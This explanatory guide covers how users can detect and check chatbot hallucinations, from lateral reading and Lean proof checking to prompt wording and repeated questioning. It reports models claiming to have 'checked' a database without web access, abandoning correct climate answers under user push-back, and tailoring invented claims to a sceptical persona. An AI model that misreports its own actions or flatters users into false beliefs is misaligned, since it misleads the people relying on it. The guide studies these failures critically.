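The manager should check the first two claims but can skip the third, although it is the most likely to be wrong. The closing date would be worth checking even if the chatbot got such dates wrong only once in 1,000 times, because the expected loss would still be £2. Better models reduce the number of claims worth checking, but a two-minute check may still be worthwhile for the claims where a mistake would be most expensive.

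The formula assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only 60 per cent of errors, the expected saving on the maximum award falls from £3 to £1.80, which is still more than the check costs. The loss from a mistake should also include harm to other people, so a claim that someone plans to publish deserves more care than one they are curious about.

Users rarely know p, but a rough guess is often enough when the costs differ this much. The guess should be higher for obscure facts, exact figures, references and rules that have recently changed. An answer's confident tone does little to help users estimate p, and their own sense of knowing the subject may not help much more. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers.

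### Checking one answer step by step

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper. Claude wrongly reported that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 per cent. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that the mistake was obvious only because Illingworth had written the paper. A reader who had never seen the paper could have found the mistake in a few steps.

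**Users can split an answer into claims and check each one.** The summary contained five claims: the paper existed, it dated from 2019, it measured memory, memory improved by 27 per cent, and poetry caused the improvement. Each can be true or false separately, but a reader who confirms one may feel that they have confirmed the rest.

Users can **open the source**. The journal's own site is the safest place to look for the paper, since a search engine may list a paper only because others have cited it. Illingworth and Kirsten Jack did publish this paper in *Climate Risk Management*, but in 2018, so the summary had the year wrong.

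**The reader can check whether the source supports the claim.** Searching the document for "27" takes a few seconds and would turn up no such result. But a figure may appear only in a chart or in words, so the reader should also look at what the researchers did. They ran poetry workshops with two community groups in Manchester and Bristol, and analysed the poems to learn what the participants thought about environmental change. They didn't study memory, so they couldn't have found that poetry improves it.

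A program that only checks whether references exist would miss a summary that overstates a real source. Illingworth says that invented references have more or less stopped appearing in the answers they get from AI tools, but that summaries still claim more than their sources do. For example, a summary may describe a correlation as a cause. Illingworth cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 summaries with the original scientific texts, in which most of the ten models generalised more broadly than the texts did. Such errors take longer to catch than an invented figure, because the reader has to compare the strength of two statements. Illingworth estimates that it takes two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it.

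**Lateral reading** means leaving a text to check its claims and origin against independent sources. If a paper reports a 27 per cent improvement, the reader still needs to know whether the journal is reputable, whether anyone has challenged the result, and whether other studies have found the same thing.

Lateral reading is central to SIFT, a method that the digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield developed for judging material online. The letters stand for four moves:

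- Stop before reading further or sharing.
- Investigate the source by seeing what others say about it, instead of relying on its own "about" page, as Willison (2025) summarises this step.
- Find better coverage of the same claim.
- Trace claims, quotations and images to their original context.

Caulfield explains in *SIFT for AI* that SIFT was an alternative to long checklists, one of which had six headings with four or five questions under each. SIFT instead gives people things to do, such as searching for an organisation's name together with the word "Wikipedia". For a chatbot's answer, investigating the pages it cites makes more sense than investigating the chatbot. Two pages that agree aren't independent if one was copied from the other or if both repeat machine-written text.

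Users can check a claim by tracing it to its origin. In one of Caulfield's classes, students ask an AI search tool about a study that seems to show that chocolate improves memory. The tool links to a news page, which links to the paper. The paper's highlights mention flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate. A student who stopped at the news page might have thought the chocolate claim was confirmed. Caulfield says it often takes two links to reach the paper.

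Caulfield has since adapted SIFT for AI as three moves: get it in, track it down, follow up. The user first gives the claim to a chatbot that can search the web, without worrying about the wording. They then trace a claim from the answer to a real source, and ask further questions about the evidence. In one demonstration, about whether the company Bowlero was bad for bowling leagues, Caulfield didn't read the first response and immediately asked for the evidence on both sides. In the chocolate exercise, Caulfield asked whether the industry had paid for the study, and the model found the paper's conflict-of-interest statement and answered no.

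Users can ask a chatbot follow-up questions to find evidence, which helps those who don't know what to look for. But these answers can also be wrong, so users still have to open the sources. Caulfield teaches students to "eventually ground claims outside the LLM".

Most of the evidence for lateral reading, which means leaving a page to consult other sources, comes from tests on websites rather than chatbot answers. *Althea* (2026) summarises research in which professional fact-checkers, who read laterally, did much better than novices who read deeply within a page. Fact-checkers also have more experience, so this comparison can't show how much of their advantage comes from lateral reading. Teaching people to evaluate sources improves their judgement, but the effect fades without practice.

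Practising with an AI assistant may not make people better at judging news on their own. *Althea* describes a month-long study by Rani and colleagues in which conversations with an AI immediately improved people's ability to judge news. Four weeks later, their accuracy without help had fallen, mainly because they were worse at spotting fake stories. Only 67 of the 105 people recruited finished the study, so the result is tentative.

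### Aids to checking

Many AI tools try to save users from reading a whole source. Some show the passages that seem most relevant, and others have a model explain why an answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these aids with the full text in an experiment with 162 people.

Participants judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30 per cent were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a model's explanation.

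| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The differences in overall accuracy were too small to be statistically clear, but they hide a large difference in the kinds of mistakes people made. The last two rows of the table follow from the reported averages. If a is the share of right answers that people accepted and b is the share of wrong answers that they caught, then

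correct judgements = 0.7a + 0.3b

answers accepted = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

Solving these for each group gives the percentages in the table, which are approximate because 30 per cent is an average. People who saw explanations accepted nearly every right answer but missed about three in five errors. Those who saw passages caught most errors but rejected about one in six right answers.

The passages are therefore the better aid for someone who can open the full article when in doubt. A reader who rejects a right answer then loses a few minutes, while accepting a wrong one may do much more harm. The passages also worked best for simple facts. For lists and summaries, people with the full article judged more accurately than those with explanations, and people with the passages fell somewhere in between. Three paragraphs may leave out something a summary depends on.

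The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected anyway. Participants, however, had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The result is good evidence against relying on a model that is defending an answer. A model that gives the case for and against might do less harm, and Irons and colleagues mention earlier work in which this approach showed promise.

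### Searches that strengthen a false belief

Searching online can also make people more likely to believe something false. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge popular news articles that professional fact-checkers had also rated. In the first experiment, people saw articles within two days of publication. Those encouraged to search online were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19 per cent.

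In the second experiment, 1,010 people judged a false article, searched for information about it, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true. Only 5.8 per cent of those who had called it true changed their answer to false. The effect was about the same when the researchers repeated the experiment three to six months later, even though fact-checkers had had more time to respond. Articles on COVID-19 also produced a similar effect.

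Aslett and colleagues argue that searching increased belief in false stories because searches often lead to "data voids", subjects on which a search engine finds little reliable material. Reliable news organisations may ignore a false story, while low-quality sites copy it from one another. If the story uses distinctive phrases, anyone who searches for them finds the copies. In a fifth experiment, which recorded people's Google results, the increase in belief was concentrated among those who got low-quality results. People who get such results may search differently from others, so this evidence is weaker than the finding that searching increased belief.

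In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching online, the opposite of what Aslett and colleagues found. The effect of a search seems to depend on what people find and how they use it. Aslett and colleagues encouraged people to search, which is different from training them to read laterally and testing whether they did.

A small experiment suggests that search results can have a similar effect when people check a chatbot, as Huang and Hong (2025) report in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*. They asked 15 people to judge 30 ChatGPT answers about Alzheimer's disease, first from memory and then with Google results beside them. With the results, participants accepted more of the 28 right answers and also tended to accept more of the two wrong ones. Those who opened more links caught more errors.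 This is weak evidence because only two answers were wrong, but it fits the idea that reading the pages is a better check than glancing at search results.

If data voids are the problem, searching for the underlying event in one's own words, instead of copying a phrase from the answer, should help. A claim that only obscure sites repeat is best treated as unconfirmed, however many of them there are.

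### Claims a machine can check

A computer can do most of the checking for some claims. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it.

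About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, but the three withdrawn ones didn't, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. A proof in Lean spells out each step in a formal language, and the program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Lean would normally reject a proof with a sign error that breaks the argument, however convincing the prose around it.

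Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, so somebody has to confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper. Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A Lean version that says "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this version as a well-formed statement, but would not accept any proof of it.

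A more common problem is that the code proves something true but less than the paper claims. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered more. But a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could still assume the code proved the conjecture, just as a reader who checks only that a reference exists could assume it supports the claim.

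Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math*, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena reported that people still hadn't done all the necessary checks for many of the papers, but saw no reason to expect them to fail. An expert can often compare a formal statement with the original problem in minutes, but it takes much longer when the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions. A recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 such lines.

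Even running the check can be difficult. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check the proof and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Computers can check arithmetic, run a program to see whether it works, and look up whether a reference exists. Most factual claims can't be checked automatically. An Arizona voter can't use a proof checker such as Lean to find out whether the deadline for fixing a ballot signature is 8 or 10 November. The deadline depends on current law, so the voter has to look it up on the state's election website.

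## What the wording of a prompt can and cannot do

The Arizona voter could also ask the chatbot to search the election website, to admit when it isn't sure, or to check its own answer. These instructions change the text that the model continues, which can make it more likely to decline to answer, quote a source or search. But they can't supply a fact that isn't in the model's training data, the prompt or any page it finds.

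### Permission to say "I don't know"

The simplest instruction lets the model say it doesn't know, as in "What does PGGB stand for? If you aren't sure, say 'I don't know'." This should help because post-training often rewards guessing, so a model may guess unless the user makes clear that it can abstain.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. The table converts their results into answers per 100 questions.

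| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini, with permission | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| GPT-5 mini, with confidence, points and principles | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, question only | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with permission | 48 | 23 | 30 |

Permission not to answer removed most of GPT-5 mini's errors but also half of its right answers. The model lost about one right answer for every two errors it avoided, so the permission was worthwhile only if an error did more than half as much harm as a right answer did good. Given the same permission, a small Llama model answered only 2 questions in 1,000.

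The third row comes from a longer prompt, with instructions to give a confidence score, be truthful and not assume things without evidence. The prompt also included a scoring rule of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If p is the chance of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or when p is above 70 per cent. GPT-5 mini's answers were right only 65 per cent of the time, so it still answered too readily.

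A user can also state a threshold, following the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed: "Answer only if you are more than 75 per cent confident." The evidence that models follow such thresholds is mixed. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100. Ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found the same in 11 leading models.

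Those models had to work out a threshold from a penalty, which may be harder than following a stated one. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told four models to choose an answer, rate their confidence, and give the answer only if the rating was above a given threshold. The models did use their confidence to decide whether to answer. But GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of the questions even when the threshold was 10 per cent. Each question had four options, so a blind guess would have been right 25 per cent of the time, and the model almost never had a reason to abstain.

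Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the confidence threshold stated in the prompt. In the main test, 12 versions of small open models abstained on 20 per cent of questions when the threshold was 75 per cent. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91 per cent. With that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. At the 90 per cent threshold, only 81 per cent of the answers they gave were right.

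Larger models seem to respond more to a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Moon reports that in a test by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, all four would have scored better by abstaining from every question. Developers may be able to train models to follow a threshold, though *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* describes an earlier attempt that left hallucination rates largely unchanged.

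Users can instead ask for a confidence score and apply the threshold themselves. When Wang and colleagues did this for the heavier penalties on a very hard exam, GPT-5 mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The model was still so overconfident that it would have scored higher by always abstaining, which scores 0. Confidence scores are also more informative for some models than for others. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and was clearly more confident when it was right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly every answer a score either near 25 per cent, the score for a blind guess, or above 80.

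### Neutral questions

Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major fell in a pond. A better prompt would have been "Is there any record of John Major falling in a pond?", because a request for a description is most naturally followed by a story, whereas "no" is an equally natural reply to the neutral question.

Users can also influence an answer by saying what they believe. The Nerve reports a test in which the campaign group Global Witness posed as two invented people to question three chatbots about climate change. "April Peters" trusted scientists and mainstream news, while "Harry Smith" was a vaccine sceptic who disliked scientists. All three chatbots gave April fairly reliable answers. Grok and ChatGPT gave Harry very different ones, and Grok made up a United Nations study on net zero. Meta's chatbot answered both in much the same way. The test was small, with only two characters,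 but its results are a reason to leave one's opinions out of a factual question.

Neutral wording probably matters less for famous falsehoods. In de la Fuente and colleagues' election audit, the models almost never affirmed these, even when the question assumed they were true. Neutral wording also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. Three chatbots gave wrong answers to the neutral question "What does PGGB stand for?"

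### Source text and exact quotations

A user who already has the relevant document can put it in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to supply the fact from its training. The charity manager could paste in the grant guidance and write: "Using only this text, when does the fund close? Copy the exact sentence that says so. If the text doesn't say, write 'not stated'." The manager can then search the guidance for the quoted sentence, which takes a few seconds and will expose an invented quotation.

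*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports tests of an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing. The instruction stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from making up answers, but it also made them abstain on 10 per cent of the questions they could have answered. Both models are old, and the instruction worked less well on the older GPT-3.5.

*Bridging the computational-experimental gap* used a "context-only" prompt to have a model classify research abstracts about possible Alzheimer's treatments. The researchers checked 50 of the classifications, found no fabrication, and agreed with 82 per cent. This is weak evidence that the prompt prevents fabrication, because they didn't compare it with an ordinary prompt, and choosing a category gives a model little opportunity to invent anything.

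The harder case is a text that leaves out the fact the user needs. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gave models medical cases with missing information and let them abstain. GPT-5 abstained in only 19 per cent of the cases and GPT-4o in 38 per cent. Letting a model abstain may therefore not be enough, and it seems safer to tell it exactly what to write when the text has no answer.

A real quotation can also mislead. The guidance might give one closing date for new applicants and another for renewals, and the model might copy the wrong sentence word for word. The manager therefore needs to read the paragraph around the quotation.

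### Web search with links

A user who doesn't have the document can ask the model to find it: "Search the web for Arizona's current deadline for fixing a ballot signature. Link to the official page and say when it was last updated." This should help most with recent or obscure facts, and the user can check the answer against the linked page.

Search also exposes a model to bad pages. The Decoder describes a NewsGuard audit in which six out of ten chatbots with web search repeated a false story from the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that publish material for AI systems to pick up. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025, but then began citing its social media posts. Naming the kind of source wanted, such as the election office, is therefore probably better than listing sites to avoid. Even so, the chatbots with web search that NPR tested usually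 debunked foreign propaganda.

Asking a model to search doesn't guarantee that it will. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that Gemini models, when asked to verify a fact, often claimed to "check" a database although they apparently had no web access. Users should look for links that open and not rely on "I have checked this", since a model can generate that sentence without checking anything.

### The strongest evidence against the answer

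A model that has just given an answer tends to defend it if the user asks for an explanation. The user can instead ask, "What is the strongest evidence that this answer is wrong? Link to it. If you find none, say so." The reply may include a newer rule or a failed replication that the user wouldn't have known to look for. Caulfield made a similar request in the demonstration about bowling leagues, asking for the evidence on both sides.

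This practice has less direct evidence behind it than permission to abstain, though Irons and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on a model that only defends its answer. The request can also produce objections to a right answer, much as GPT-3.5 made up a reason for doubt when Steyvers and colleagues told it to sound unsure. Even a real objection may not bear on the claim. When researchers from UNESCO and University College London (UCL) asked models whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a climate claim, the strongest models were right only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Users can take leads from the reply, but they should judge the evidence themselves. The prompt's last clause matters because it lets the model report that it found nothing.

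### Asking again in a fresh conversation

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer next time, so a user can check for guessing by asking the same question in three new conversations. The conversations need to be separate because the model might repeat an earlier answer from the same conversation. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation and got three different answers, all wrong.

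Researchers automated this idea before most users had heard of it. In 2023 Potsawee Manakul and colleagues at Cambridge introduced SelfCheckGPT, which generates several answers to the same prompt and checks whether each sentence of the first is consistent with the others. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford published in *Nature* in 2024, first groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. It then measures how widely they are spread:

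H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. Suppose a model names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib ten times, answering KRAS G12C six times and KRAS G12D four times. Then H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. If all ten answers agree, H is 0, whether or not that answer is correct.

If a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, that shows only that it isn't answering at random. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model knows the answers to 70, guesses at 15, and has learned wrong answers to the other 15, which it repeats every time. Each guess is picked at random from ten possible answers, one of them right. If a user asks each question once, about 28 or 29 of the answers will be wrong. If the user asks three times and keeps only the answers that are the same all three times, nearly all the guesses disappear. About 85 answers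 remain, including the 15 learned mistakes, so about 18 per cent of them are wrong, and asking 100 times would barely change that figure.

Asking a different model helps if it makes different mistakes. But in de la Fuente and colleagues' audit, five of six models gave the same outdated deadline for fixing a signature in Arizona. A voter who picked two of the six at random would have had a two-in-three chance of getting that wrong deadline from both. Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement, because it shows that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one.

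### Asking the model to verify its claims

People often find it easier to check a statement than to produce one, and the same is sometimes true of models. In 2023 Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta used this in a procedure called Chain-of-Verification, in which the model drafts an answer, writes a question about each claim, answers each one separately, and then revises the draft. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York might list Hillary Clinton, but correctly answer "Chicago" when asked where she was born. In one of their tests with an early Llama model, the share of listed names that were correct rose from 17 to 36 per cent.

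A user can do the same by hand. The first prompt is "List every factual claim in this answer as a separate question." The user then asks the model each question in a new conversation, without showing it the original answer. "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" is a better check than "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?", because the second suggests an answer.

Asking a model to check its answer works only if the model has the fact and failed to use it the first time. A model that has learned the wrong birthplace for someone will give it again. A model that lacks the fact may still give a verdict. In *The Future of Facts*, some models declined to answer questions that asked for a fact, but none refused to verify a claim.

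Moon also asked small models, in a new conversation, whether their own answers were correct. If the models had answered only when the probability they gave met a threshold of 75 per cent, they would have scored 0.65, less than the 0.75 for abstaining every time. The self-checks became more useful after Moon corrected the probabilities using questions with known answers. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the models then answered 46 per cent of the questions and got 71 per cent of those right. Ordinary users don't have a set of questions for making this correction. If the model can search, they would probably do better to ask it to check each claim against a linked page.

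### Demands for brevity

Some common instructions make answers worse. In 2025 the Paris testing company Giskard published the first results of Phare, a benchmark run on 17 models (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025, *Phare*). Instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most of the models less reliable (Dora, 2025, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*). In the worst case, Gemini 1.5 Pro's resistance to hallucination fell by 20 percentage points, from 84 to 64 per cent, which digit.fyi, quoting Giskard, gives as a 20 per cent drop.

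A likely reason is that correcting a mistaken question takes more words than answering it as asked. A prompt like "Briefly, why did John Major fall in a pond?" leaves little room to explain that there is no record that he did.

The models in that test are now old, but Moon found a similar effect in 2026. Telling small models to be brief lowered their abstention rate from 20 to 9 per cent. Moon also trained a model to abstain, and at a threshold of 75 per cent it answered only 1 per cent of questions. After Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 90 per cent.

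Short answers aren't the problem in themselves. "I abstain" is a short answer, and the prompt line that offered it greatly increased abstention. Someone who wants a short answer can write, "Answer in one sentence. If you don't know or the question contains a mistake, use the sentence to say so."

### "Are you sure?"

Users often test an answer by doubting it. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a study UNESCO and UCL presented at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, examined how 15 models respond to such doubt. The researchers challenged answers the models had got right, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by offering fabricated evidence. Global Issues reports that every model gave way, and that some could be pushed to endorse false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

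Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. The models had answered about 90 per cent of neutral questions correctly, according to *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026). If they started from that level here, more than half of their answers were still right at the end, even though all 15 models gave way. But about eight in ten of the answers that changed did so when the user first disagreed, before offering any evidence.

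Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and the user objects once to each. The model gives up 27 of the right answers, roughly what the UNESCO figures imply, and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. Of the 33 changed answers, 27 (82 per cent) were originally right. A user who took each reversal as a correction would end up with many more false beliefs than before.

"Are you sure?" is milder than "I don't think that's right", and the reports don't cover how the models responded to a question alone. But neither gives the model anything new to consider except the user's apparent doubt. A user who has found a conflicting source would do better to paste it in and ask which is more reliable and why. One who only has a doubt can ask again in a fresh conversation, where the model can't see that doubt.

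### Compared with a better model or a search

Prompts that encourage abstention mostly reduce right answers along with wrong ones, while a better model can improve both. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 gave more right answers than Fable 5.1 and about half as many wrong ones. Permission to abstain removed a much larger share of GPT-5 mini's errors, but it also removed half its right answers. The tests used different questions, so the sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable.

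The choice of model can matter as much as the prompt, even between models that know equally much. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8 per cent of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated about 30 per cent of the time and Gemma about 59 per cent, because Llama abstained more often. Someone who switched from Gemma to Llama would have avoided almost half of the errors and still received the same number of correct descriptions.

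Search helps most when the model lacks the fact. If the three chatbots had never learned what PGGB stands for, careful wording alone could at best have led them to say "I don't know". A search could have found the paper that introduced the PanGenome Graph Builder.
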